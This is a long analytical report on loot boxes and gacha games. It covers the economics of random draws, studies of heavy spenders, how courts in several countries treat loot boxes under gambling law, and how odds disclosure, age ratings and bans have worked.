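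*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)^(1/γ)

If γ = 1, the buyer weighs every chance correctly. If γ = 0.65, the value in Gan's illustrations, the buyer gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4.7% and a 75% chance a weight of only about 60%. A buyer who values an item at $200 would then value a 1% chance of getting it at roughly $9, although that chance is worth $2 on average.

This seems to favor selling draws at fixed odds forever. But a buyer who thinks ahead will also give too much weight to the small chance of a huge bill, which in the example above includes a 1% chance of paying more than $900. Gan calculates the highest average profit from each way of selling to such a buyer, setting the profit from an ordinary fixed price at 1:

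| How the seller offers the item | Average profit (γ = 0.65) |
|---|---|
| Fixed price | 1.00 |
| Draws at fixed odds forever | 0.84 |
| Draws, with the item guaranteed after a set number | 1.21 |
| Best possible scheme | 1.24 |

A guarantee removes the huge bills that buyers fear most but leaves a substantial chance of a fairly large bill, which buyers take too lightly. In the most profitable scheme for the seller, a buyer who keeps failing can eventually purchase the item at its full value, on top of what they have already spent. The simpler guarantee earns nearly as much.

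Buyers who do not foresee their own behavior, however, believe that each draw will be their last, so they never consider the total bill. The 1% chance looks like a bargain to them now and will again after the next failure. In the model, the most profitable way to sell to them is to offer draws at fixed odds with no guarantee, and revenue has no upper limit if delay carries no penalty.

Gacha games have moved in the direction the model predicts for buyers who think ahead. They offered fixed odds until 2016, when *Granblue Fantasy* introduced a guarantee after 300 draws. *Genshin Impact* later set its guarantee at 90. If each draw had a flat 0.6% chance, about 58% of buyers would make all 90 draws without winning by luck. But publishers may have had other reasons for adding guarantees. Gan notes that players saw the free item as generosity, and that a 2016 Chinese rule required publishers to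 give players an idea of the maximum number of draws. The model also covers a single item of known value, while games keep releasing new ones, so a guarantee that limits the cost of one hero doesn't limit what a player spends over a year.

### Blurred odds and selected winners

Buyers in Gan's model know the true odds, but real shops often obscure them and publicize the winners. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) tested both practices in an online experiment with 401 sellers and 401 buyers in the UK. The lotteries usually paid nothing, sometimes paid 10 coins, and had a 1% chance of paying a jackpot of 100 to 180 coins. Thirteen coins were worth £1.

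One group of sellers could show only the plain odds. A second group could also merge the odds of the two prizes, so that a buyer might see a 30% chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins". A third could instead add the five best results from 400 draws, which would typically include about four jackpots, and a fourth could do both. Buyers knew how the experimenters had picked the five results. Sellers in the last three groups used at least one of these tactics in 77% to 91% of cases, depending on the group.

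| What the buyer saw | Average willingness to pay | Jackpots the buyer expected in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Plain odds | 12.7 coins | 4.9 |
| Five best results added | 16.3 coins | 9.4 |
| Merged odds | 20.0 coins | 18.6 |
| Both | 23.1 coins | 21.2 |

The lotteries were worth about 4.3 coins on average, and the true odds of a jackpot were one in 100. Once the researchers accounted for buyers' inflated expectations, the presentation had no significant further effect on what buyers would pay. This suggests that the tactics worked by misleading buyers about the odds, not by making the gamble more fun.

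Even buyers who saw the plain odds expected about five jackpots in 100 draws, although the chance was 1% per draw. Prospect theory describes a slightly different error, in which buyers know the chance is 1% but give it too much weight. The two errors would be hard to tell apart in practice. Buyers who saw clear odds bid much less, but they were still willing to pay about three times what the lottery was worth. That multiple may be too high for real purchases, because buyers were bidding for a possible bonus and not with their own money. The comparison between presentations is more reliable, though sellers chose the presentations and researchers did not assign them at random.

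### What 2.5 million players did

The most detailed evidence on actual spending comes from a free Japanese puzzle game that ran from 2015 to 2019. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) uses the publisher's full records of 2.52 million players, including every round and every loot box draw. Players matched colored gems to win 173 stages in order, with up to four characters to help them. They got stronger characters by playing or from loot boxes, which normally cost five coins each or 50 coins for eleven. Players earned coins in the game or bought them for roughly $0.60 to $1.20 each.

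Loot boxes accounted for 96% of the purchased coins that players spent. Only 1.5% of players (37,294 people) accounted for 90% of the purchased coins. The industry calls such heavy spenders whales. Amano and Simonov compared them with other players to find out what each group gets from a loot box.

Players may open loot boxes because a stronger character helps them win, or because the draw itself is enjoyable or hard to resist. After a lucky draw, a player who wants to win should go back to playing, while one who opens boxes for the draw itself should open another. Since luck decides who gets a strong character, comparing lucky and unlucky players works much like an experiment.

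Amano and Simonov scored each player's four best characters on a scale from 8 to 24. Among players with weak characters, a one-point increase in this score made regular players 8.8 percentage points less likely to open another box, but heavy spenders only 3.1 percentage points less likely. Among heavy spenders who already had strong characters, a lucky draw made no detectable difference to whether they opened another box.

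Boxes also became much less useful as the game went on, yet players kept opening them about as often. Early in the game, one or two boxes were enough to raise the chance of winning a stage by one percentage point, but near the end it took 50 to 60. Players were also much more likely to open a box if they had just opened another. Regular players and heavy spenders both opened a box about 8% of the time after playing a round. After opening a box, regular players opened another 64% of the time and heavy spenders 80%.

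To measure the two motives, Amano and Simonov built a model in which a player repeatedly chooses to play a round, open one box, open eleven or quit for good. The immediate value of opening a box is

*u* = α + η*d* − γ*m*

Here α is the appeal of the draw itself, *d* is 1 if the player has just opened a box and 0 otherwise, γ is how much the player dislikes paying, and *m* is the number of coins the player must buy. Any help from a new character is counted separately, as an improvement in future play.

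The estimated α was −1.72 for regular players and 0.11 for heavy spenders, so the draw had little or no appeal of its own for regular players. The momentum term η was 1.13 for regular players and 2.02 for heavy spenders. Usefulness in play made up about 90% of a loot box's value to regular players but only 3% for heavy spenders.

### Spending caps compared with a ban

Amano and Simonov then simulated several rules. In the table, "value" is the model's estimate of what players gain, and each cap limits a player's total lifetime spending.

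| Simulated rule | Value all players get from playing | Value heavy spenders get from boxes | Publisher's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 cap | Almost unchanged | 99.9% of before | 87% of before |
| $300 cap | Almost unchanged | 98% of before | 62% of before |
| $100 cap | Almost unchanged | 84% of before | 24% of before |
| No paid boxes | Down 2% | About half | None |
| No boxes at all | Down 23% | None | None |

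No regular player in the simulations reached even the $100 cap. Amano and Simonov conclude that caps are better than a blanket ban, because a ban would take away boxes that regular players find useful. But the 23% loss comes from removing all boxes, including those that players open with coins they have earned. Removing only the paid boxes lowers the value players get from playing by just 2%. The main argument against that narrower ban is that the publisher would earn nothing from boxes and might not make the game. That argument assumes the publisher could not sell the characters at fixed prices instead, which the study could not simulate.

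The estimate that heavy spenders get 97% of a box's value from the draw itself may also be too high, because it includes all the value that winning the main stages doesn't explain. The model leaves out special events, even though players spent more rounds on them (121 million) than on the main stages (97 million). If heavy spenders wanted strong characters for events, the model would attribute that value to the draw. Players who took part in more events did have a stronger taste for loot boxes.

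The contrast between regular players and heavy spenders is partly one between beginners and veterans. The median player reached only stage 4. At stage 5, usefulness accounts for 94% of a box's value to regular players and 22% to heavy spenders. By stage 50 the shares are 7% and 4%, too close to tell apart given the margin of error. Regular players who stay that long also seem to open boxes mainly for the draw itself.

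The momentum term is also hard to interpret. When Amano and Simonov set it to zero, simulated revenue fell by 91%. A high η could mean that players find it hard to stop, or that they save up coins and open several boxes in one sitting. The model cannot separate harmless enjoyment from a loss of self-control, and it counts both as value to the player. If part of that value is compulsion, a low cap would harm heavy spenders less than the table suggests and might even benefit them.

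In *Discussion* (2024), Ibnat, an economist at the FTC, asks whether the revenue lost under a cap reflects harm that heavy spenders do to themselves but don't take into account. Ibnat also questions the assumption that players do not anticipate the cap. Players who anticipate it might save their allowance for a favorite character or treat it as a target.

The simulated publisher does not react to the cap either. In a separate simulation without a cap, revenue more than doubled and the number of rounds played fell by 19% when stages were about 10% harder to win. A publisher that lost its largest payments to a cap might make the game harder so that more players spend up to the limit. The results therefore support a cap in the game as currently designed, but they do not show how much of the benefit would remain if the publisher redesigned it.

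### Heavy spenders and harmed spenders

A small share of young players also accounts for most of their group's spending. Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19, of whom 818 had paid for something in a game during the past year. The highest-spending tenth of these payers accounted for 61% of the total. This figure covers all in-game purchases and excludes pupils who paid nothing, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.5% in the Japanese game.

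Spending is similarly concentrated in other markets. *Lottery Spending* reports that the top tenth of American lottery players accounted for 58% of spending, and cites a study in which the top fifth of cannabis users in Colorado accounted for about 65% of demand. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* found that the quarter of customers who used both betting and gaming products supplied 55% of the net revenue of seven large operators. Gambling and drugs can do harm, but concentration alone does not show how many of the biggest customers are harmed, because a few keen collectors with plenty of money would produce the same figures.

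In the Austrian survey, 12 of the 85 heavy spenders (14%) screened positive for gaming disorder, compared with 4% of other payers. The pupils in both groups who screened positive accounted for only about 10% of the spending.

Players without a disorder may still spend more than they can afford. The heavy spenders' families were no better off than other payers' families. These pupils spent an average of about €1,005 in a year, while the typical paying pupil had €50 a month, or €600 a year, for everything. Some heavy spenders may have had larger allowances or jobs, but others were probably spending money they needed for something else.

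Random rewards may also raise spending more among people who already have gambling problems. After *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes, players with more severe gambling problems cut their spending more than players with less severe problems, according to an exploratory analysis in *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*.

A publisher can identify its heavy spenders from payment records alone. To find out which of them are harmed, it would also need to know what they can afford, whether they can stop and whether they regret the purchases. Amano and Simonov had data on every transaction in the game but none on age, income or gambling problems. A spending threshold would also miss a child who spends €60 that the family needs for food.

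## Are loot boxes gambling in law, and what did banning them as gambling achieve?

Courts and regulators have disagreed about whether the same football card pack is gambling. Evidence of harm, such as how many players get into trouble, usually plays little part in these decisions because gambling laws define a kind of transaction. A judge asks what the player paid, what depended on chance and what the player could win.

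### Stake, chance and prize

American gambling laws generally require a stake (which lawyers call consideration), an outcome that depends on chance, and a prize. If any of these is missing, the product is not gambling. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* describes how publishers try to avoid the definition, and cautions that their approach rests on a shared reading among video game lawyers, not on settled law. Other countries use similar elements but define them differently.

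A publisher can argue that players stake nothing of value because a draw uses only gems, which have no value outside the game. This argument is weak when the publisher sells the gems for dollars, and it has failed at least once when players could get the currency free by waiting. In *Kater v. Churchill Downs*, a 2018 case described in *Slot Machines in Disguise* (Baldocchi, 2026), the claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it because players needed the virtual currency to keep playing, which made it a "thing of value" under Washington law.

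Chance is harder to remove, though Valve has tried. In France, *Counter-Strike* players can see what a case contains before they pay to open it. But they must buy that item before they can look inside another case, so they are still paying for a chance at the next item. In *Loot Box State of Play 2023*, a survey of loot box law around the world, Xiao (2023) calls this change dubious and unlikely to stand up to scrutiny.

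Most of the disagreement is about the prize. Britain's Gambling Act 2005, for example, requires the prize to be "money or money's worth". A publisher can try to stay outside such a law by locking each prize to the winner's account.

| | Stake | Chance | Prize of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box of costumes that players cannot sell | Yes, if players buy the draw or its currency | Yes | No, under most laws |
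| Tradable *Counter-Strike* case | Yes, the price of the key | Yes | Probably, because players can sell the contents |
| Football card pack | Yes, if players buy the pack | Yes | Disputed, because the publisher forbids sales for money but players make them anyway |

In a suit over loot boxes sold through Google's app store, a federal court in California held that a player's enjoyment of an item was not a "thing of value" under the state's law. According to Cote's *Loot Box Update*, the court said that the outcome might be different if players could trade or sell their prizes outside the game, but Google's terms of use forbade that. A company's terms can therefore help keep its product outside gambling law, even if some players ignore them.

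The *Counter-Strike* case comes closest to ordinary gambling. Baldocchi reports that a key costs $2.49 and that rare skins, the decorative finishes that players win, can sell for hundreds or thousands of dollars. But sellers on Valve's own market receive account credit that they can spend only in Valve's store. To get cash, players buy hardware with the credit and resell it, or sell their skins on outside markets.

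The football pack is harder to classify. Players can buy or earn packs, and they use the footballers they draw to play matches that depend largely on skill. Several European decisions depended on these details.

### One football pack, several answers

The British government decided in 2022 to rely on industry self-regulation rather than extend the Gambling Act to loot boxes. Under the Act, a loot box falls outside gambling law if its contents have no monetary value. This exempts costumes locked to an account, and also football packs if the law ignores sales that the publisher forbids. The exemption applies much less clearly to boxes whose contents players can trade. Xiao argues that, on a plain reading of most countries' gambling laws, boxes with sellable contents are illegal without a license, but that most regulators have not acted against them. British and Australian authorities have instead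 acted against third-party websites where people gamble with skins.

Belgium reached the opposite answer because its law does not require a cash prize. The law covers games in which a player stakes something, chance plays at least some part, and the player may lose the stake or win a gain of any kind. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission, the country's gambling regulator, concluded that paid loot boxes are illegal gambling whether or not players can sell the contents. Because the commission had no power to license them, its finding amounted to a ban, even though parliament had passed no new law.

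In the Netherlands, the gambling regulator treated the footballers in *FIFA* packs as prizes with a market value. In 2019 it ordered Electronic Arts to change the packs or pay a penalty of up to €10 million. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, quashed the penalty on March 9, 2022. It held that the packs were not a separate game of chance, because players mostly obtained and opened them as part of a larger football game that depended on skill.

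This argument is about where one game ends and another begins, so it could apply even to a pack with a very valuable prize. It also depends on how most players use packs, and the previous section showed that the heaviest spenders can use the same loot box very differently. The Dutch ruling gives no separate treatment to someone who buys hundreds of packs and rarely plays a match.

In 2023 an Austrian district court decided that *FIFA* packs were illegal gambling, partly because there was a market where players could sell what they had won. The court ordered Sony, which had sold the packs through its PlayStation store, to refund a player. The judgment became final that spring, but a district court's decision does not bind other Austrian courts. The case still showed that a buyer can ask for a refund without waiting for a regulator to act.

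| | Must the prize have a money value? | Is the pack a game of its own? | Result for football packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Not the deciding question | Outside gambling law if the prizes stay in the game |
| Belgium | No | Yes | Illegal |
| Netherlands | Yes | No | Legal |
| Austria (2023 judgment) | Yes, and resale counts | Yes | Illegal |

### New definitions in Spain and Norway

A legislature can also write a new definition. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, loot boxes in practice already meet Spain's definition of gambling. The government nevertheless drafted a separate law for "random reward mechanisms" in 2022, because games had become so similar to online gambling that people might confuse the two. The draft would have barred minors from loot boxes. The consumer affairs ministry withdrew it in early 2024, citing possible damage to the games industry's creative and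 economic development.

The category returned in June 2024 in a draft law on protecting minors online. Under that draft, a random reward mechanism has three features:

1. The player activates it with money, or with a key, currency or other item bought directly or indirectly with money.
2. The result is uncertain.
3. The player gets a virtual object that can be exchanged for money or for other virtual objects.

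The first feature closes the virtual currency loophole. The third is broader than most gambling laws because it covers items that can be traded only inside a game. *Counter-Strike* cases would clearly qualify, and football packs probably would too, since players can trade footballers for coins inside the game. But if a court read the definition literally, it would not cover a costume that its owner cannot exchange for anything. That is a large gap in a law meant to protect children, who can spend just as much on a costume they cannot resell.

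On October 14, 2026, Wagner (2026) reported in *Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority Proposes Ways To Classify Lootboxes as Gambling* that Norway's gambling authority had proposed three alternative ways to amend the country's general definition of gambling. The parliament and the culture ministry had asked for proposals to protect consumers from loot boxes and from gambling with skins. The options are advice to lawmakers and do not change the law.

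Finland's experience suggests that a wider definition may not be enough. Finnish prosecutors dropped a loot box case in 2019 because they lacked jurisdiction. A member of parliament later proposed widening the definition of a lottery, but that alone would not give prosecutors authority over a foreign publisher. Xiao found that Brazil's legislature had two bills before it in 2023, one to legalize loot boxes and one to criminalize them.

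### The suits against Valve

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve in a state court on February 25, 2026. In the complaint, James called the company's loot boxes "quintessential gambling", according to Reuters' *New York sues video game developer Valve* (2026). The suit relies on the state constitution's ban on gambling and on criminal laws against promoting it.

James argues that Valve's loot boxes meet the usual test for gambling because players stake money when they buy a key, chance determines which skin they get, and the skin is a prize of value, since Valve lets them sell it. James wants Valve to repay players who lost money, according to Courthouse News Service's *New York accuses gaming giant Valve of getting kids hooked on gambling* (2026).

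Valve compares its cases to packs of baseball cards, which people have long bought, traded and resold. In a statement reproduced in Sports Litigation Alert's *Valve Responds to the New York Attorney General Lawsuit* (2026), the company said that its items are purely cosmetic and that most players open no boxes. It said it had locked more than a million accounts that outsiders were misusing for gambling, fraud and theft. It refused the attorney general's demand to stop players transferring their items, saying that players should keep the right to do so.

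In May 2026 Valve asked the court to dismiss the case. Insider Gaming's *Valve Cites Pokémon Cards, Happy Meals, and Labubus as Potential Collateral Damage* describes the 42-page motion. Valve argues that James's reading would outlaw any sale involving chance if the buyer could later resell the item for cash, including sales of Pokémon cards, Happy Meals and surprise boxes of Labubu dolls. It also argues that the state is applying the law retroactively, that new rules are a matter for the legislature, and that skins are constitutionally protected expression. PC Gamer's *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit* reports that Valve also claims skins have "subjective and aesthetic value", as baseball cards do.

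The comparison with trading cards gives Valve only limited help. It is a serious argument, because a test that counted every sale of resellable surprise items as gambling would be absurdly broad. But American courts have never settled whether card packs are gambling, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. In the 1990s and 2000s, buyers sued card makers under racketeering law, and judges dismissed the cases without deciding that question. They found that the buyers had received the cards they paid for and so had not suffered the kind of injury that law requires.

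Unlike a typical card maker, Valve also runs the market where players resell their skins and, according to Baldocchi, takes 15% of each sale. Players only license their skins, whereas card buyers own their cards. A court could use these differences to rule against Valve without making every pack of baseball cards illegal.

If Valve stopped all transfers as a remedy, its cases would be more like the boxes of unsellable costumes that most gambling laws don't cover. Players would no longer be able to recover some of their money, and Valve could keep selling random draws.

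#### Two class actions in Washington

Players filed two proposed class actions, *Flauto* and *Matamoros*, in federal court in Washington on March 9 and 11, 2026. Both rely on a state law that lets people recover what they lost in illegal gambling, and on a consumer protection law that could triple the amount. The plaintiffs compare the loot boxes to slot machines, citing the opening animation, the unpredictable rewards and the illusion of near misses.

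The *Kater* decision should help the plaintiffs, since it gave "thing of value" a broad meaning. But they also have to show that they lost something. Valve can reply that every case contains an item, so even an unlucky buyer received what was on offer. The card buyers lost on much the same reasoning, although it may count for less when the item is only a license.

Valve has already won one suit over loot boxes in Washington. In January 2022 a federal court rejected parents' claims that the company had failed to disclose gambling-like features, because the parents had never seen the material they said was deceptive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Valve Beats Loot Box Gambling Lawsuit in Latest Blow to Parents* (2022).

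Valve's motion to dismiss is the latest reported step in the New York case. As of early December 2026, no court in any of the three cases is reported to have ruled on whether opening a Valve loot box is gambling.

### What did Belgium's ban change?

After its 2018 finding, the Belgian regulator threatened to have companies prosecuted if they sold loot boxes. Some removed the boxes from the Belgian versions of their games. Others withdrew whole games or never released them in Belgium.

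Several years later, Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games on Apple's Belgian App Store for *Breaking Ban* and found that 82 sold loot boxes (random rewards for real money).

Xiao designed the study carefully, submitting the method for review before collecting any data, which made it harder to adjust the count to fit a conclusion. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* confirms that none of the data existed when reviewers accepted the plan. Choosing games by revenue also made sense because it covered the games on which Belgian players spent the most.

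Xiao puts the share of top-grossing mobile games with loot boxes at about 75% in Western markets. The Belgian figure is seven percentage points higher, so it shows no sign of the large fall that an effective ban should have produced. It doesn't mean that the ban made loot boxes more common, because with only 100 games the gap could easily be due to chance, and the comparison is with other countries, not with Belgium before 2018.

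#### What a sales chart can miss

A top-100 chart can understate how many companies obeyed the ban. If a publisher withdraws a game from Belgium, the next game moves up to take its place, so the withdrawal isn't counted.

Suppose a share *s* of games would normally sell loot boxes, and a fraction *c* of those leave the country. If the games lower down the chart are similar, the share with loot boxes after the chart fills up again is

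*s*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *sc*)

With *s* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.40, the result is about 64%. If the same 40% of publishers had kept their games on sale but removed the boxes, the result would be 45%. Xiao's 82% is well above both figures, so publishers of the top iPhone games probably did not comply on that scale, unless loot boxes would otherwise have been far more common in Belgium than elsewhere.

The study did not cover console or computer games, where some of the best-known withdrawals took place. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* notes that Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium. Activision Blizzard never released *Diablo Immortal* there. So the ban affected some large companies. It may also have shifted some of their business to competitors that ignored it, although Xiao counted games and did not measure where players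 spent their money.

#### Why so many games kept selling them

The simplest explanation is that companies had little reason to fear prosecution. The Belgian regulator and the justice minister both acknowledged that the volume of games made the law hard to enforce. Some publishers also seem not to have known about the ban, since they acted only after Xiao's results came out. Players could also get around it by changing the country setting on their Apple account, which gave them access to games that publishers had removed from the Belgian store.

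The Belgian Gaming Commission has since changed its position. Xiao's *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* cites a December 2024 report in which the commission said that the general ban had "proved difficult to enforce". The commission also concluded that banning paid random items was "not desirable", though it wanted measures to keep players safe.

One month later, the Enterprise Court of Antwerp confirmed that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium, although the regulator no longer wanted a ban. The case, *LS v Apple*, concerned the App Store, and the court cited Xiao's evidence that the store was not complying. The court also referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but the parties settled before it ruled.

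Xiao presents Belgium as a warning to countries considering a similar ban. The warning is persuasive for a ban that a small regulator must enforce against a very large number of publishers, but less so for bans in general, because Belgium hardly tried to enforce its own. Apple controls which iPhone games appear in its store, so a regulator could put pressure on Apple instead of pursuing each publisher separately. The Antwerp case offers some support for this approach, but the settlement left open how much responsibility a store must take.

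Xiao's study also cannot show whether the ban reduced harm, because it counted games with loot boxes and did not measure what Belgians spent or how many developed gambling problems. Players of the console games that removed their loot boxes may have benefited even though the iPhone chart looked much the same.

### What the gambling test leaves out

Much of the law depends on whether a player can sell the prize, but this may not be a good guide to harm. Resale may make a box riskier, since the link between loot boxes and problem gambling is stronger among players who sell what they win. But Zendle and colleagues found in 2019 that the link exists whether or not players can cash out. A player can also spend a month's income on a costume they can't resell, and most gambling laws would not treat that purchase as a bet.

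The test also makes classification all or nothing. Spain, for example, requires licensed gambling to have strict limits on advertising, alerts about risky behavior and monthly summaries of a player's activity, according to Bird & Bird. Any of these might help someone who spends too much on prizes that cannot be sold, but the gambling rules do not require them for products outside the definition. Age ratings, published odds and bans on sales to minors can apply to loot boxes that are not classified as gambling.

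A publisher can also remove chance and still pressure players to buy. It could sell the rare hero at a fixed price of $200, add a false countdown and show the offer right after a defeat. This would not be gambling, because the player would know exactly what the money buys.

Adaptive monetization systems widen this gap, because the gambling test applies to the draw and not to how the publisher sells it. The stake, chance and prize are the same whether players find a box in the shop or get a message about it, timed by software for when they are likely to give in, so the result of the test is the same too.

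## How else have regulators restricted loot boxes, and have the rules worked?

Gambling law doesn't cover most loot boxes in most countries, so regulators have tried narrower measures. They have made publishers state the odds, banned one especially costly design, raised age ratings, barred sales to children, sued under consumer law and asked the industry to regulate itself. Researchers have mostly judged these measures by counting the games that comply. They have rarely measured whether players then spend less or suffer less harm, so even a rule that most games follow may not have helped anyone.

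### Publishing the odds

Mainland China has required publishers by law to disclose loot box odds since 2017, Taiwan since January 2023 and South Korea since March 22, 2024. A player who knows that a prize has a 1% chance can work out roughly what it will cost. None of these governments ran an experiment beforehand to see whether players would do this.

The South Korean law requires publishers to give the odds for every item, state whether the box is on sale permanently or for a limited time, and explain any guarantee that applies after a set number of draws. Xiao and Park (2025), in *Better than industry self-regulation*, checked the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games during the law's first weeks. They played each game for up to an hour, stopped at the first paid loot box and looked for its odds. Ninety of the games had loot boxes, and 76 of those (84.4%) disclosed the odds.

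Researchers have made similar counts elsewhere. The British figure below comes from *What are the odds?*, and Xiao and Park supply the rest.

| Place and date | What required the odds | Share of games with loot boxes that disclosed them |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China, early 2024 | A specific law | 96.9% |
| South Korea, early 2024 | A specific law, in its first weeks | 84.4% |
| UK, mid-2021 | Apple's App Store rules | 64.0% |
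| Netherlands, mid-2024 | Regulators' reading of general consumer law | 34.9% |

Xiao and Park conclude that a law works better than the industry's own rules. The ranking fits that conclusion but is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The Dutch figure is low partly because casino-style games made up 24% of the Dutch top 100. Without those games, it rises to 48.4%. South Korean publishers had also been under an industry disclosure code since 2017, and its administrator regularly reported compliance above 90%. The administrator had reasons to overstate compliance, but Xiao and Park did not do their own count before the law took effect. Some of the 84.4% may therefore be due to the old code.

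South Korea enforces its law, unlike Belgium, which has not enforced its ban. In the first 100 days, the Game Rating and Administration Committee, the country's ratings body, examined 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections. Publishers made 185 of them. The culture ministry issued formal orders in five of the remaining 81 cases, all against foreign companies, and none had complied when the committee reported in July 2024.

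Ignoring such an order can in theory lead to prison, but the more likely penalty is a fine of up to ₩20 million, about $14,500. A game that makes $1 million a month earns that much in about ten hours. The committee's stronger threat is to ask Apple and Google to remove a game from their South Korean stores. The committee acknowledged that this could also hurt players, who would lose access to things they had already bought.

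Counting disclosures also doesn't show whether the odds are true. Of the complaints the committee received, 49% alleged that a publisher had manipulated the odds, and 37% were about missing odds. In January 2024, South Korea's consumer protection regulator fined Nexon ₩11.6 billion (about $8.9 million) for deliberately publishing false odds in *MapleStory*. The investigators could rely on internal company documents, but an outsider would have to open boxes and count the prizes. At $2 a draw, testing 10,000 boxes would cost $20,000 for a single table of odds.

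### Can players find the odds, and do they use them?

Many of the South Korean disclosures were hard to find. Xiao and Park called a disclosure "reasonably prominent" if the odds appeared automatically or behind a button that mentioned probabilities. Only 31 of the 90 games (34.4%) met that standard. The most common method was a small generic symbol, such as a question mark, which players had to tap without knowing what it would show. In *EA Sports FC Mobile*, a button labeled "Probability information" led to an error page. *Mafia42* directed players to an outside web forum that requires an identity check for full access.

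Only 54 of the 90 games gave odds for each item, as the law requires. The others that disclosed odds gave them for whole categories. Suppose a game states a 2% chance of a "legendary" prize and has ten legendary items. If all ten are equally likely, a player who wants a particular one has a 0.2% chance per draw and needs 500 draws on average, compared with 50 to get any legendary item. If they are not equally likely, the player cannot work out the cost of getting a particular one.

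Xiao and Park looked at only one box per game, usually the easiest to find. A later British inspection covered every box found within an hour of play. In that inspection, 63% of games disclosed odds for at least one box, but only 8.6% disclosed them for every box. Researchers have also found minor boxes without disclosed odds in China, so the high figures in the table probably overstate how often players can see the odds for a given box.

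There is little evidence on how seeing the odds affects players. Xiao and Park describe research on Chinese players in which most of those who had seen the odds said they had not changed their spending. About 20% said they spent less and about 10% said they spent more. These are players' own estimates, and even if they are right, revenue could rise, fall or barely change, depending on how much each group spends.

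That result seems to conflict with the experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, in which buyers offered much less when they saw plain odds than when sellers merged the odds of two prizes. But each buyer saw only one presentation, with nothing to compare it to, and the merged odds misled those who saw them. Published odds probably help most when they replace a misleading figure, and help less when players already know the prize is rare and want it anyway.

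### Japan's ban on one design

In 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency declared "complete gacha" illegal under existing rules on prize promotions. In this design, players draw random items and win a special prize only after collecting a full set. The large mobile publishers dropped it within weeks.

The design exploits a misjudgment about progress. Suppose a set has ten equally common items. When a player holds *k* of them, the chance that the next draw is new is (10 − *k*)/10, so the next new item takes 10/(10 − *k*) draws on average. The full set takes

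10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29.3 draws

The first nine items take about 19.3 of these and the last one takes 10. A player with nine of the ten items seems 90% finished but has paid, on average, only 66% of the total cost. If the last item is also rarer than the others, the gap is much larger.

A ban like this is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector can recognize the design without knowing the odds or anything about the players. But it did not cover ordinary gacha, which Japanese publishers kept selling at fixed odds. The ban removed one of the most expensive kinds of random draw, but players could spend the same money on another kind.

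### Age ratings and warning labels

In 2020 two ratings bodies, the ESRB in North America and PEGI in Europe, introduced a label that reads "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google's app store did not carry it. In South Korea, Xiao and Park found 31 games with loot boxes but no such notice on Google's store, and reported them to the ratings committee. The committee confirmed the problem in all but one, which it could not examine, and promised to have the games labeled.

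Some ratings bodies now give games with loot boxes a higher age rating. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M, which means they are not recommended for children under 15. The M rating is only advice, so younger children can still buy these games.

A rule that covers only new games also misses much of the market. Of the 83 games with loot boxes in Britain's iPhone top 100 in January 2024, 66 were still in the top 100 six months later. Players can keep spending in the same game for years, and a rule that exempts older games gives their publishers an advantage over newcomers.

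PEGI's change is stricter. Since June 2026, it has rated newly submitted games that sell random items PEGI 16 or higher. This raised the football series *EA Sports FC* from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16. In October, the British body that runs PEGI ratings began raising the ratings of older games that are sold only as downloads, according to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026).

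Age ratings restrict boxed games more than phone games, where loot boxes are much more common. British shops may not sell a boxed game rated PEGI 16 to children under 16, so Indie Tooling's description of ratings as the part of the British system "with real teeth" is true of those games. A phone game's rating does nothing unless a parent reads it or has set the phone to block games above a certain age. A new PEGI rating also does not automatically change what parents see on an iPhone. Apple used its own age ratings when researchers examined its store in 2024, and 22 of the 81 loot box games in that July's British top 100 were rated suitable from age four.

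### Brazil's ban on sales to minors

Brazil has banned loot boxes in games aimed at children or teenagers under Law 15.211/2025, in force since March 2026. PocketGamer.biz's *Brazil bans loot boxes for under 18s in online child safety measure* lists the possible penalties: a warning with a deadline to fix the problem, a fine of up to 10% of the company's turnover in Brazil, or a temporary suspension. A company with a Brazilian turnover of $50 million could be fined up to $5 million, far more than South Korea's $14,500.

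According to PocketGamer.biz, the law seems to let adult-rated games keep their loot boxes. A publisher can therefore remove the boxes, sell the contents at fixed prices, or accept an adult rating and change nothing else. The last option costs the publisher little if children can keep playing by entering a false date of birth. Those children might even be worse off, because a publisher that officially has no child players has less reason to protect them.

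The number of loot boxes in popular Brazilian games is therefore a poor measure of the law's success. Researchers would also need to record each game's age rating before and after March 2026, and test whether a player who claims to be 15 can still reach the shop, since the law's effect on children depends mostly on that access.

### General consumer law

Regulators can also act against loot boxes without a special law if the seller has misled its customers. The main American example is the FTC's January 2025 settlement with HoYoverse over *Genshin Impact*. HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million and not to sell loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose the odds and the exchange rates between its currencies, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money.

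These terms go further than most of the loot box laws above. Showing the price directly in dollars addresses the chain of Crystals, Primogems and Wishes, which disclosing the odds alone would leave in place. But the settlement binds only one publisher, and it came more than four years after the game's release. Other companies can take it as a warning, but the United States has no general loot box law that binds them.

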